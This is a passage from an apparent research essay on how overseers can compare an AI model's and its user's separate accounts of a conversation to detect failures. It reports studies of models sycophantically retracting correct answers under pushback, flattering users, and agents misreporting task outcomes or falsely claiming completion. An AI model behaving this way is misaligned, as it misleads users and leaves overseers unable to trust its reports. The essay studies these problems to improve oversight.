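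An LLM judge classified the 32,340 replies by what happened to the claim and, separately, by how the model treated the user. Models kept the original claim in 65.0% of replies, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it in 1.5%. Yet 85% of replies validated the user in some way, for example by apologising or agreeing that the user had a point.

A model could apologize for a claim and still keep it. One model correctly answered that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. When the user doubted this, it replied, "You are right! The Berlin Wall fell in 1989. My apologies for the error." Models kept their claim in 58.7% of replies with an apology, compared with 68.1% of replies without one. An overseer who searched transcripts for apologies would therefore find many from models that had not changed their claim.

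What an apology means also depends on the model. When Grok 4.1 apologised, it kept its claim more than 85% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 retreated from its claim more often than not. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of all replies, but DeepSeek 7B did so in 40%. Some of these retreats may have been sensible, as when a model withdrew medical advice and told the user to see a doctor. The judge agreed only moderately with a human about how far a claim had changed, so the distinction between keeping and dropping a claim is more reliable than the finer categories.

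Pushback can do more harm than good when a model is weak. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, challenged two very small models on trivia questions. The models changed 42% and 43% of their correct answers to wrong ones, while the same pushback fixed only about 13% of wrong answers. If half of 100 answers were initially correct, challenging all of them would introduce about 21 errors and repair six or seven. Larger models change their answers less often, but pushback still affects them. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers. False counter-claims reversed correct judgments 13% to 27.5% of the time, and the rate for OpenAI's older o3 was 18%.

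Newer models generally give way less often when a user repeats a demand. Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, tested 60 models in scripted situations in which a user pressed the same demand over four messages. The rank correlation between a model's release date and how often it gave way was −0.67. In a second set of six situations, Anthropic's models gave way 7% of the time, xAI's 12%, OpenAI's 38%, Google's 44% and Meta's 58%.

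Much of that difference came from one situation, in which a user planned to leave nursing school in the last semester to run an online shop. GPT-6 Sol warned about the plan twice. When the user asked it to be happy for them, it said it was and apologised for dwelling on the risks. Parikh counted this as giving way but accepted that a reasonable person might do the same. The model had said nothing false, but an overseer who read only its last messages would not know that it had warned the user. Because people tend to rate sycophantic answers more highly, giving way may also make the user's account more favourable.

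### What a retraction proves

By itself, a retraction proves only that the model changed its stated position after a challenge. It is evidence of an error to the extent that the model retracts wrong claims more often than right ones. If a model retracts whatever the user disputes, its retraction adds no evidence beyond the user's complaint.

It also matters whether evidence supports the complaint. When coding agents retracted reports that developers had disputed, the record usually showed that the reports were wrong, whereas the scripted challenges had no evidence behind them.

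*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that a user who doubts a correct answer is the person least able to notice that the model is wrong to retract it. Suppose the airline customer insists that she is on the morning flight, and the assistant apologises and agrees. The accounts now match, but the database still shows her on the evening flight. An overseer can find the error only by checking the booking, and the retraction has removed the disagreement that would have been a reason to check.

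### After the user withdraws a false claim

A false claim can keep affecting a model even after the user takes it back. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, had a simulated user argue for a wrong multiple-choice answer with growing insistence, then tried several ways of undoing the effect. The measure compares the model with itself:

remaining influence = probability of the wrong answer after the repair − its probability in a clean conversation

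On one set of difficult questions, Mistral-7B gave the wrong answer a probability of 9% in a clean conversation and 92% under pressure. After the user asked it to ignore the earlier messages, the probability was still 75%, which is 66 percentage points higher than in the clean conversation.

Shnaidman tested seven models on two sets of questions, making 14 combinations. By a strict standard, a user's retraction restored normal behaviour in two combinations, and asking the model to verify its answer did so in three. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary worked in 11. Deleting the history worked in all 14, as expected, because it removed all the pressure. Adding trusted evidence while keeping the history raised accuracy to 92.9%, compared with 36.8% after a plain request to start afresh. That evidence was built from the answer key, so the result shows what an overseer could achieve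 with good evidence.

These were small open models, and the conversation history included their own earlier answers. Some of the lasting effect may therefore have come from the models staying consistent with those answers, much as self-attribution bias makes models judge work they have just done more leniently. Whatever the cause, a report requested at the end of a disputed conversation may still reflect a complaint that the user has withdrawn.

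Starting a new conversation doesn't always help, because some assistants carry notes from one conversation to the next. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated users who expressed a misconception, then tested whether models that had answered a related question correctly would switch to the user's mistaken answer. On moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched 1.6% of the time when it had the whole earlier conversation and 40.2% when it had notes extracted by the memory system Mem0. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

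Mem0's notes tended to preserve the user's belief without the assistant's correction. On the moral questions, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the misconception (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% if the user then accepted the criticism. This seems to conflict with Shnaidman's result, where retractions rarely worked. The results probably differ because the notes recorded the user's final view, while Shnaidman's models still had every insistent message in their context. The models and questions also differed. Summaries that kept both sides of the conversation reduced the rate from 41.0% to 12.8%, so the problem lies largely in what the memory system saves.

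### What a model's account does to the user's

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) measured how explanations affect belief, using exam problems that participants would struggle to solve themselves. Each person saw eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. The five groups had 25 people each.

| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
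|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| The answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and reasoning texts persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this only in part. An argument for the answer raised acceptance of correct answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong ones by about four, while the full reasoning raised acceptance only of correct answers. Arguments on both sides reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about seven points. This is promising, but in a group this size it amounts to roughly seven judgments. More clearly, people accepted about half of the wrong answers whatever they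 saw. Users' agreement therefore adds little to the model's claim when they can't check the work themselves.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions alone, then saw an AI's answer, and finally saw its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation, but the explanation raised their confidence. In experiments with 301 people, *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) found that longer explanations raised confidence without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

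This effect doesn't appear everywhere. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that neither of two kinds of explanation changed people's confidence in their decisions. The system's stated certainty changed it slightly, from an average of about 5.6 out of 7 when certainty was low to about 5.9 when it was high. A confident closing report could therefore affect a user's verdict even if it explains nothing.

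A plausible list of an agent's steps can also reassure people. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who accepted a wrong result often said the process looked reasonable. The researchers then designed a new display, which helped 12 people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

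Users may judge an agent's work more accurately when they can see more of the record. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, asked 20 regular users of AI agents to judge whether finished tasks had succeeded. Users who saw the agent's final output and a checklist of completed steps were right in 7 of 23 sessions. Users who could also open a diagram built from the agent's logged actions were right in 15 of 23. However, every task contained an error, so a person who rejected everything would have had a perfect score. Users often missed failures without the diagram, but the study can't show whether the diagram would also have led them to reject sound work.

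A conversation can change what people remember. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), a chatbot asked witnesses misleading questions about a robbery and confirmed their wrong answers. This produced nearly three times as many false memories as the control condition, and a week later 36.8% of responses still repeated the suggested errors. Ordinary assistants aren't designed to mislead, so their effect is probably smaller. But an overseer can't assume that waiting a week will restore the account the user would have given before reading the model's report.

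### Agreement without influence

The two sides can also agree on something false without either persuading the other. One task in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, although residents pay different prices. Only two of the 12 participants noticed. The others may never have thought about residency, in which case they would have missed the problem however the agent had reported its work.

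Mistakes in the request can have the same effect. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, the agent was supposed to post summaries of articles on a chosen topic to a chat channel and put the rest in a spreadsheet. The written instructions swapped the two groups, and the agent followed them. A user who hadn't noticed the mistake could honestly report that the agent had done what it was told, and the agent could report the same.

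Or suppose the airline customer is booking for her manager, who asked for a flight "next Friday". She passes on the phrase, and both she and the assistant take it to mean the coming Friday, but the manager meant the Friday after. An overseer who questioned the customer and the assistant separately would get the same wrong date from both.

A list of the agent's assumptions would reveal some of these problems. In an exploratory test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants caught 65% of wrong results when the display listed requirements and assumptions, compared with 39% when it showed a flowchart of the agent's steps. The tasks differed between displays, and the researchers had prepared the lists by hand. An agent writing its own list might leave out an assumption it hadn't noticed it was making.

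### Asking each side separately

An overseer who wants two independent accounts should get each one before that side sees the other's. The user needs to see the result, such as the departure time in the airline's database, but not the model's description of it. The overseer could switch off the model's memory and ask for its account in a copy of the conversation that ends before the user's verdict. Asking in a new conversation instead would also reduce self-attribution bias.

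In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants were right less often when they answered alone than after they saw the AI's answer. To get both an independent judgment and a likely more accurate one, an overseer could follow the study's design and record the user's judgment, show the model's account, and then ask again. The overseer could compare the first judgment with the model's account and use the second as the user's considered view. The overseer could also ask how confident the user is at the start, because each additional point of initial confidence cut the odds that a participant would adopt a conflicting AI answer by about 42%.

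Questioning the model and the user separately keeps each from seeing the other's final account, but they have already influenced each other throughout the conversation. The model has worked from the user's descriptions, and the user has read the model's progress reports. The airline customer, for example, has already read the words "Friday's flight" before anyone questions her. Her opening request is less affected because she wrote it before the assistant replied, so the overseer can compare it directly with the booking.

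## What can be inferred when two informants disagree?

Even if an overseer questions the model and the user separately, their accounts will sometimes disagree, and the overseer must decide what the disagreement means. Clinical psychologists have long had the same problem when they assess children. They usually give similar questionnaires to parents, teachers and often the child, and the answers often conflict. De Los Reyes, Tyrell and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques*, cite two reviews, of 119 and 341 studies, which both found an average correlation of 0.28 between different people's reports about the same child.

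Some disagreement between parents and teachers may come from bias. A depressed parent, for example, may notice and remember more of a child's bad behaviour than a teacher does. But the child may also behave differently at home and at school, in which case both reports can be right.

### The Operations Triad Model

To tell these possibilities apart, De Los Reyes, Thomas and colleagues proposed the Operations Triad Model in *Principles Underlying the Use of Multiple Informants' Reports* (2013). This framework for interpreting reports from several people distinguishes three situations. The examples here apply it to AI.

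| Situation | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Converging operations | The reports support the same conclusion. | The user says the program still crashes, and the agent admits that its fix failed. |
| Diverging operations | The reports differ because the informants saw things that really were different. | A plugin starts normally in the agent's test against a stand-in program, but hangs when the user runs it with the real one. |
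| Compensating operations | The reports differ because of a flaw in the measurement, such as an unreliable informant or mismatched questions. | The user rates how pleasant the chat was, and the model reports whether the booking changed. |

De Los Reyes and colleagues developed the framework because they saw a contradiction in their field. Researchers said they wanted several informants because each one sees something different, but used methods that treated every difference as error. Some counted a symptom only if all informants reported it (an "and" rule), and others counted it if any informant did (an "or" rule).

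Under the framework, researchers decide what they expect before they collect data. If they expect agreement, they set a threshold, such as 80% of the outcome measures supporting the same conclusion. If they expect a meaningful disagreement, they have to show that each informant's reports are reliable and valid, that the informants answered equivalent questions, and that the disagreement matches an independent measure of the behaviour. If any of these checks fails, they test whether measurement error explains the disagreement.

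In one laboratory study, researchers observed children with a parent and then with an unfamiliar examiner. Children who were disruptive with the parent were more likely to have been reported as disruptive by only the parent, and those who were disruptive with the examiner were more likely to have been reported by only the teacher. The conflicting reports therefore contained information about where each child misbehaved.

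An overseer could make similar checks by asking the model and the user the same question, such as "Is the booking now what the customer asked for?", and comparing their answers with the record. But parents and teachers see a child in different places, while the model and the user take part in the same conversation. *Using informant discrepancies in report of parent–adolescent conflict to predict hopelessness* discusses a similar case. Parents and adolescents are both present at their quarrels, so different access to what happened is unlikely to explain why their accounts differ. If the model and the user disagree about whether the model offered a refund, one of them has probably misread or misremembered the chat. But if they disagree about whether a program works, each may have evidence that the other lacks.

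The framework also classifies patterns across many cases, so an overseer can't use it to determine which kind of disagreement a single conversation contains. De Los Reyes and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence for diverging operations comes from children's outward behaviour.

### Do disagreements predict anything?

If disagreements contain information, they should help predict what happens later. Ferdinand, van der Ende and Verhulst (2004) tested this with Dutch 15- to 18-year-olds in *Parent-adolescent disagreement regarding psychopathology in adolescents from the general population*. The adolescents and their parents filled in matching questionnaires about the adolescents' problems, and the researchers questioned the adolescents again four years later.

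When parents reported far more delinquent behaviour than the adolescents did, the odds of later contact with the police or courts were almost nine times as high as when the two scores were similar. No parent or adolescent score predicted this outcome on its own. Across 12 kinds of bad outcome, 16 measures of disagreement had some predictive value, and six still did after the researchers accounted for the separate reports.

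An overseer should treat the result about delinquency with caution, even though a model that reports on its own conduct is in a similar position to the adolescent. Only 23 of the young people had been in contact with the police or courts, and some other outcomes had just four cases. The researchers also ran 288 analyses in the first stage alone. They estimated that 18 of the significant results were due to chance and marked the 18 smallest effects as the most likely to be. Only one of those was a disagreement effect, but with so few cases, chance can produce large effects too. The researchers also entered each individual report only as above or below a cutoff, so a measure of disagreement may have recovered information that the cutoff discarded.

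The same three researchers found much less when they compared parents with teachers in two studies from 2007. *Parent-teacher disagreement regarding behavioral and emotional problems in referred children* followed 532 children for an average of 6.3 years and found that disagreement did not help predict their outcomes. *Parent-teacher disagreement regarding psychopathology in children* reached the same general conclusion, although children whose parents reported more aggression than their teachers did had a higher risk of suicide attempts or self-harm. Neither study included the child's own account, so they don't refute the earlier one.

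The direction of the effect can also depend on what the informants disagree about. *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support* found that disagreement about parents' psychological control predicted more depressive symptoms a year later, while disagreement about their support for the child's autonomy predicted fewer.

### Why subtracting one report from the other misleads

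Laird and De Los Reyes (2013), in *Testing Informant Discrepancies as Predictors of Early Adolescent Psychopathology*, raised a more basic objection. Researchers often measure disagreement by subtracting one informant's score from the other's. If C is the child's score and P is the parent's, they are testing this equation:

outcome = b₀ + b₁(C − P) = b₀ + b₁C − b₁P

The equation forces the two reports to have equal and opposite effects. If only the child's score matters, the difference will still correlate with the outcome, because the difference is calculated from the child's score.

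The same mistake is easy to make with AI models. If a model rates all its work 9 out of 10, the gap between its rating and the user's is always 9 minus the user's rating, so the gap adds no information to the user's rating. A company could find that large gaps predict failures and wrongly conclude that comparing the two accounts had helped predict them.

Laird and De Los Reyes recommend keeping the reports separate and adding their product:

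outcome = b₀ + b₁C + b₂P + b₃C² + b₄CP + b₅P²

The term b₄CP tests whether the meaning of one report depends on the other. The squared terms prevent a curved effect of a single report from being mistaken for that dependence. In every analysis of data from 218 mothers and adolescents, the difference scores failed at least one condition for valid use. But five of 18 terms combining the two reports predicted antisocial behaviour or depression, when chance alone would produce about one.

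Only two of those five results linked disagreement to the worst outcomes. For example, depression was highest when adolescents reported a lot of rule-breaking and their mothers reported little. In the other three, agreement was more informative. Antisocial behaviour was highest when both reported a lot of rule-breaking, and depression was lowest when both reported little conflict or a very accepting parent.

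A more recent study also found the highest risk where parent and child agreed. *Parent-child discrepancies in reports of pre- and early adolescent level of personality* (Boone, LaRocca and colleagues, 2026) grouped 432 children aged 10 to 15 by how much difficulty the children and their parents reported in the child's sense of self and relationships.

| Who reported greater difficulty | Children | Had ever had suicidal thoughts |
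|---|---|---|
| Neither | 227 | 7.9% |
| Parent only | 76 | 23.7% |
| Child only | 79 | 29.1% |
| Both | 50 | 48.0% |

Each report was informative even when the other person disagreed, so discarding either one would have lost information. But the disagreement itself may have added none. The rate was 7.9% when neither the parent nor the child gave a high report. It was 15.8 percentage points higher when only the parent did, and 21.2 points higher when only the child did. Adding both increases to 7.9% gives about 45%, close to the 48% found when both gave high reports. Sulyok, Miklósi and colleagues (2024), in *The discrepancies in parent and teacher reports of children’s behavioral inhibition*, likewise found that preschoolers whom both parents and teachers rated as highly inhibited had the most emotional and peer problems.

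The study by Boone and colleagues also shows how the choice of outcome can favour one informant. Parents reported more strain on themselves when they had also reported greater difficulty in the child, but not when only the child had reported it. Similarly, users' complaints would probably seem very accurate if they were tested against the same users' later ratings. A fair test needs an outcome that neither the user nor the model supplied, such as the state of the airline's database.

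### A worked example with 1,000 conversations

How much an overseer can learn from the verdicts depends on how often each side flags real failures and sound work. The model flags a conversation by admitting failure, and the user flags one by complaining. Not flagging a conversation counts as judging it a success. This example uses assumed numbers. Of 1,000 conversations, 200 failed. The model flags 20% of the failures and 2% of the sound conversations, and the user flags 21% and 3%.

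The model therefore flags 40 failures and 16 sound conversations, and the user flags 42 and 24. Under conditional independence, the user flags the same share of the failures the model flagged as of the failures it missed. The rest follows from that:

- Both sides flag 21% of the model's 40 failures, which is 8.4.
- The model alone flags 40 − 8.4 = 31.6 failures, and the user alone flags 42 − 8.4 = 33.6, which makes 65.2 verdict disagreements.
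- Neither side flags the remaining 200 − 8.4 − 65.2 = 126.4 failures.
- Among the sound conversations, both sides flag 3% of the model's 16, or about 0.5. That leaves about 15.5 flagged by the model alone and 23.5 by the user alone, or 39 in total.

The chance that a verdict disagreement indicates a failure is then 65.2 ÷ (65.2 + 39), or about 63%.

| Conversations selected | Failures | Sound conversations | Share that failed |
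|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 40 | 16 | 71% |
| User flags | 42 | 24 | 64% |
| Both flag | 8 | 0.5 | 95% |
| Exactly one flags | 65 | 39 | 63% |
| Either or both flag | 74 | 40 | 65% |
| Neither flags | 126 | 760 | 14% |

When the model's and user's accounts disagree, the chance of failure rises from 20% to 63%, so a disagreement would be a good reason to read the transcript. But in most failures, neither the model nor the user flags a problem, and an overseer who read only the transcripts with disagreements would find about a third of the failures.

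The 63% is also sensitive to the inputs. It would fall to 26% if only 50 of the 1,000 conversations had failed, and to 41% if users flagged 10% of sound conversations instead of 3%. A 10% rate is plausible, since users in Huang's study pushed back on 7% to 19% of the replies that a judge considered correct.

Reading every conversation that either side flags always catches at least as many failures as reading only those that exactly one side flags, because it includes the failures that both flag. In this example, reading about nine more conversations would catch eight more failures. An overseer who only wants to find failures should therefore read everything that either side flags.

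Knowing who raised the flag helps with diagnosis. If only the user complained, the overseer can start by checking for a false success or a misunderstood request. If only the model admitted a fault, the tool calls are a better place to start, and the overseer may need to tell the user about a problem they haven't noticed. The two accounts can still differ in content when neither raises a flag, but these calculations use only verdicts.

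### Estimating the failures that nobody flagged

Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to count animals they can't see. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check what share of a later catch is marked. *On a Method of Estimating Birth and Death Rates and the Extent of Registration* (Chandra Sekar and Deming, 1949) applies the same idea to written records. It compares official registers in India with interviewers' lists to estimate how many births and deaths both missed.

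In the 1,000 conversations, the user flagged 8.4 of the 40 failures that the model flagged, or 21%. If those 40 are typical of all failures, the user's 42 flags must also represent 21% of the total:

total failures = failures flagged by the user × failures flagged by the model ÷ failures flagged by both

This gives 42 × 40 ÷ 8.4 = 200, the correct answer, even though neither side flagged 126 of those failures.

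The overseer first has to read the flagged conversations and remove the false alarms. Putting the raw flags into the formula would give 66 × 56 ÷ 8.9, or about 416 failures. Chance can also change the estimate a lot, because the overlap is so small. The estimate would be 280 if both sides happened to flag six of the same failures, and 153 if they happened to flag 11 of the same ones.

Correlated accounts cause a more serious problem, because reading more conversations doesn't fix it. If both sides tend to notice the same obvious failures, the overlap grows and the estimate shrinks. This table fixes the number of failures at 200, holds the number of flags from each side constant, and varies only the overlap.

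| Failures flagged by both | Estimated total | Failures neither side flagged | Share of verdict disagreements that are failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 420 | 122 | 65% |
| 8.4 | 200 | 126 | 63% |
| 20 | 84 | 138 | 52% |
| 40 | 42 | 158 | 5% |

With an overlap of 20, the overseer would find 62 failures by reading the flagged conversations. The estimated total of 84 would imply that only 22 remained, when the actual number would be 138. In the extreme case, shown in the last row, the user flags every failure that the model flags, so almost all the disagreements are false alarms.

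The accounts can be correlated even if neither side has influenced the other. Suppose 40 of the 200 failures are obvious, such as a crash, and 160 are subtle. The model flags 32 of the obvious failures and 8 of the subtle ones, and the user flags 24 and 18. If the two sides flag failures independently within each kind, both flag about 19 of the obvious failures and one of the subtle ones. The overlap is then 20, so the formula gives 84 again.

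Chandra Sekar and Deming addressed this problem by grouping similar cases and making a separate estimate for each group. Here that would correctly give 40 obvious failures and 160 subtle ones. However, the estimate for subtle failures would depend on the one or so that both sides flagged. If by chance both flagged the same two, the estimate would drop to 72.

A third source could help detect the correlation. Charamut, Racz and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health*, tested the Satellite Model, which compares informants to navigation satellites. Several satellites in the same position can't locate anything, so researchers should choose informants who see the child from different positions. Parents rarely see how an adolescent behaves with unfamiliar peers, so the study added observers who watched recordings of these interactions.

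For an AI agent, the third source could be an automated check of the database. Suppose it finds obvious and subtle failures equally well. With an overlap of 20, the user would have flagged about 50% of the failures the model flagged, but only 14% of those it missed. Under conditional independence, both figures would be 21%.

### Estimating both sides' accuracy without knowing the truth

Capture–recapture requires someone to confirm the flagged failures, but a method from medical statistics does not. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) showed how to estimate the accuracy of two imperfect tests without a gold standard test to reveal who has the disease, by applying both tests to two groups of people with different rates of the disease.

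The two tests are the model's verdict and the user's. Suppose harder tasks cause 500 failures in a second group of 1,000 conversations, while the model and the user remain as accurate as before. The overseer sees only the flags, which average as follows.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 8.9 | 21.3 |
| Only the model flags | 47.1 | 88.7 |
| Only the user flags | 57.1 | 98.7 |
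| Neither flags | 886.9 | 791.3 |

The six unknowns are the failure rate in each group and each side's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. The four counts in each group add up to 1,000, so each group gives three independent numbers, or six in total. A single group would give only three numbers for five unknowns, which isn't enough.

The information comes from how often the flags coincide. In the first group, the model flags 5.6% of conversations and the user flags 6.6%. If their flags were unrelated, they would both flag about 3.7 conversations in 1,000, but they both flag 8.9. Under conditional independence, the excess arises only because both sides flag failures more often than sound work. If p is the failure rate, then:

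excess = 1,000 × p(1 − p) × (model's sensitivity − its false-alarm rate) × (user's sensitivity − their false-alarm rate)

For the first group, this is 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.18 × 0.18, or about 5.2, which matches the difference between 8.9 and 3.7. The overseer can recover the correct values of all six unknowns by repeating this calculation for the second group and using the change in each side's flag rate between groups.

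The method depends on several assumptions:

- The two groups have different failure rates.
- Each side's sensitivity and false-alarm rate are the same in both groups.
- The two accounts are conditionally independent within each group.
- Each side flags failures more often than sound conversations. Without this assumption, a second solution, with "failed" and "sound" swapped, would fit equally well.

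Conversations that meet the second assumption would be hard to find. Groups with different failure rates usually have different tasks or users, which can also change how many failures people notice. In Potts and Sudhof's study of fluency, for example, failures were visible far more often in the most fluent conversations than in the least fluent.

If the accounts are correlated, the method can give a precise answer that is badly wrong. Suppose 10% of the failures in each group are flagged by both the model and the user, instead of the 4.2% expected under conditional independence. This is the earlier case with an overlap of 20. The method would then estimate failure rates of 7% and 18%, when the true rates are 20% and 50%. It would also estimate that the model and the user each catch more than half of all failures, when each catches about a fifth.

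That wrong solution fits all the counts exactly, so the overseer could not detect the error from the counts alone. The overseer could detect it by reading some of the conversations that nobody flagged. In the first group, a random sample of 100 of these conversations would contain about 15 failures, while both capture–recapture and the Hui–Walter method would have predicted about two.

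## Could comparing the accounts reveal failures that neither shows alone?

In the early 2010s, researchers training telephone assistants to recommend restaurants compared two verdicts on each call. They paid people to call with an assigned task. Afterwards, a program checked the assistant's answers against the task, and the caller said whether the call had succeeded. The researchers trained the assistant only on calls where the two verdicts matched and discarded the rest.

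They did this because paid callers often strayed from the task. Su, Vandyke and colleagues report in *Learning from Real Users* (2015) that, in their experience, this happened at least 20% of the time. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a caller who had to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address, but never asked for the address. The program counted the call as a failure, but the caller counted it as a success. Training on the program's result would have penalised an assistant that had answered every question correctly.

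The rule is only a partial precedent for oversight. The program based its verdict on the assigned task, so nobody asked the assistant for its own account. The researchers treated disagreement as noise to remove, whereas an overseer would want to read those calls. In the restaurant example, the disagreement correctly identified a caller who had left without something the task required.

The rule also wasted calls. One assistant needed about 850 calls to obtain 500 usable ones, and another needed about 700. Gašić, Mrkšić and colleagues (2016) still used it with paid callers in *Dialogue manager domain adaptation using Gaussian process reinforcement learning*. It could not work with real customers because nobody had assigned them a task, so the program had nothing to compare their answers with.

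The 2015 replacement was a neural network trained on simulated calls, where the caller's goal was known. It learned to estimate from the course of a call whether the assistant had supplied everything the caller asked for. Callers rated 89.5% of calls successful when the assistant had been trained with this network and 84.9% when it had been trained with the matching rule, though the difference could be due to chance. The network could not detect needs the caller never mentioned.

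The 2016 replacement learned from callers' own ratings. After an initial period, it requested a rating only when it estimated the chance of success at between 15% and 85%, which led to about 150 requests in 850 calls. In calls where it didn't request a rating, it detected only 52% of the failures that callers reported, though it raised almost no false alarms. An overseer who questions users only when a model's confidence is low would also miss failures that the model confidently classifies as successes.

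### Questioning both sides

*When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings by models with ratings by people. Twenty-five older adults talked with a robot and rated the conversation. Five language models then read the transcripts, took the robot's role, and rated how each person had found the conversation.

The models' ratings of enjoyment correlated with the participants' own at 0.46 to 0.72. For comfort, the correlations were negative, from −0.44 to −0.67, so the people the models rated most comfortable tended to be those who had found the conversation strangest. The models also overestimated satisfaction, interest and comfort, with comfort nearly a point too high on a five-point scale.

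In a live pilot, four lab members talked with a robot running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The person and the model each rated every turn without seeing the other's ratings. Two participants discussed consciousness and souls with the robot and afterwards gave the conversation the maximum score for strangeness, while the model gave it the minimum. The discrepancy revealed something the model had missed. But the conversations had no task, so the pilot couldn't test whether such discrepancies reveal failures at a task.

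No published study appears to have questioned a model and its user separately about a task and then compared the discrepancies between their accounts with the outcome. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) collected most of the data such a study would need. Nine models used websites on behalf of simulated users, each played by another model with a written profile. The data for each run included the agent's final reply, the simulated user's verdict and a separate check of the result.

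On tasks that involved changing a website, 800 runs failed the check, but the simulated users judged 56% of those runs complete. Some of those users were right. The researchers examined 343 runs that scored worse than runs of the same task in its original wording. In 138 of them, the agent had stopped early because the user wanted a draft or a chance to review the work.

| Other runs that scored worse | Runs | User judged the task done |
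|---|---|---|
| The agent's reply misreported the outcome | 75 | 55% |
| The agent's reply was accurate | 130 | 41% |

So more than half of the users who saw a misleading reply raised no objection. The 41% is more surprising, because those users had an accurate description of work that failed the check. They may have overlooked the problem, or the check may have required something they no longer wanted. Li and colleagues did not test disagreement as a detector, and their simulated users are rough substitutes for people. Two human annotators matched the simulated user's satisfaction rating only about 37% of the time, although they were usually within one point.

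### Two reports of success

If the model always reports success, comparing its verdict with the user's adds nothing to the user's complaints. *CURA* (2026) describes an agent that never declared failure in 361 tasks, although about a fifth of its claims of completion were false. The case for asking both the model and the user what happened, and not only whether it went well, depends on finding failures in conversations that both report as successful.

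Research on human conversation shows how comparing two accounts can reveal a failure that neither shows alone. *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2025) studied 128 dialogues in which one person guided another along a route. Each had a map the other couldn't see, and the maps differed slightly. The researchers used GPT-5 to record separately which landmark the speaker meant and which one the listener thought the speaker meant.

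The two people had different landmarks in mind in only 1.8% of references. The figure was 12% when a landmark appeared twice on the guide's map and once on the follower's. In one dialogue, both people talked about "a vast meadow" but meant different meadows. The misunderstanding ended when the follower added that the meadow was just below the blacksmith's, which was true of only one of them.

The airline customer's request for "Friday's flight" is similar to the meadow example. In the version most favourable to comparing accounts, she meant a morning flight but typed only "Friday", the assistant booked the evening flight, and she replied only "Thanks". Her request, the assistant's report and the database are all consistent, and nobody has complained. Asking her when her flight leaves would expose the problem while there was still time to change the booking.

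### A short questionnaire

An overseer could turn this into a routine procedure:

1. Ask the model and the user separately what was asked for by the end of the conversation, what was delivered, and what remains undone. Ask for details that someone could check, such as dates, amounts, file names and recipients.
2. Split the answers into single claims and pair those that concern the same thing.
3. Classify each pair as matching, conflicting, or too vague to compare, and list separately any claim that only one side made.
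4. Look up the disputed facts in the record.

The model should be asked about this particular conversation rather than its general habits. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models said in 96.4% of responses that they typically admit mistakes explicitly, but they did so in only 22.9% of the relevant cases observed.

A completed form for the airline might look like this.

| Question | Assistant's answer | Customer's answer | Comparison | Record |
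|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was asked for? | Move the booking to Friday | Move the booking to Friday morning | Conflict over the time of day | She typed "Friday" |
| What was delivered? | A seat on Friday's 18:40 flight | A seat on Friday's morning flight | Conflict over the flight | The booking is for 18:40 |
| What remains undone? | Nothing | A receipt for the change fee | Only the customer mentions it | The airline charged a fee and sent no receipt |

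The record shows which flight she has and what she typed, but not what she meant, so the reviewer should class the failure as an ambiguous request that the assistant didn't clarify. The airline can offer her the morning flight without deciding whose fault it was.

Users and agents also disagree in practice about what was asked. *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025) describes an agent that misread a request for a spreadsheet as a request for a survey, and created a survey. If the user and the agent had each described the request, one would have said "spreadsheet" and the other "survey", which would have made the mistake obvious.

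Matching the claims will produce false conflicts, because people use different names for the same thing. In the map dialogues, the apparent rate of misunderstanding fell from 7.1% to 1.8% when the researchers treated pairs such as "cliffs" and "sandstone cliffs" as one landmark. About three quarters of the apparent conflicts were therefore differences in wording.

A model that does the matching can also miss real conflicts. In one dialogue, the guide mistook the finish for the start, and the two people misunderstood each other for nearly half the conversation. GPT-5 didn't detect the problem when it began. The researchers think this was partly because it had access to both maps and treated the contradictions as noise. An overseer could reduce this risk by having the model match the two sets of answers before giving it the record.

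### Simpler ways to find the same failures

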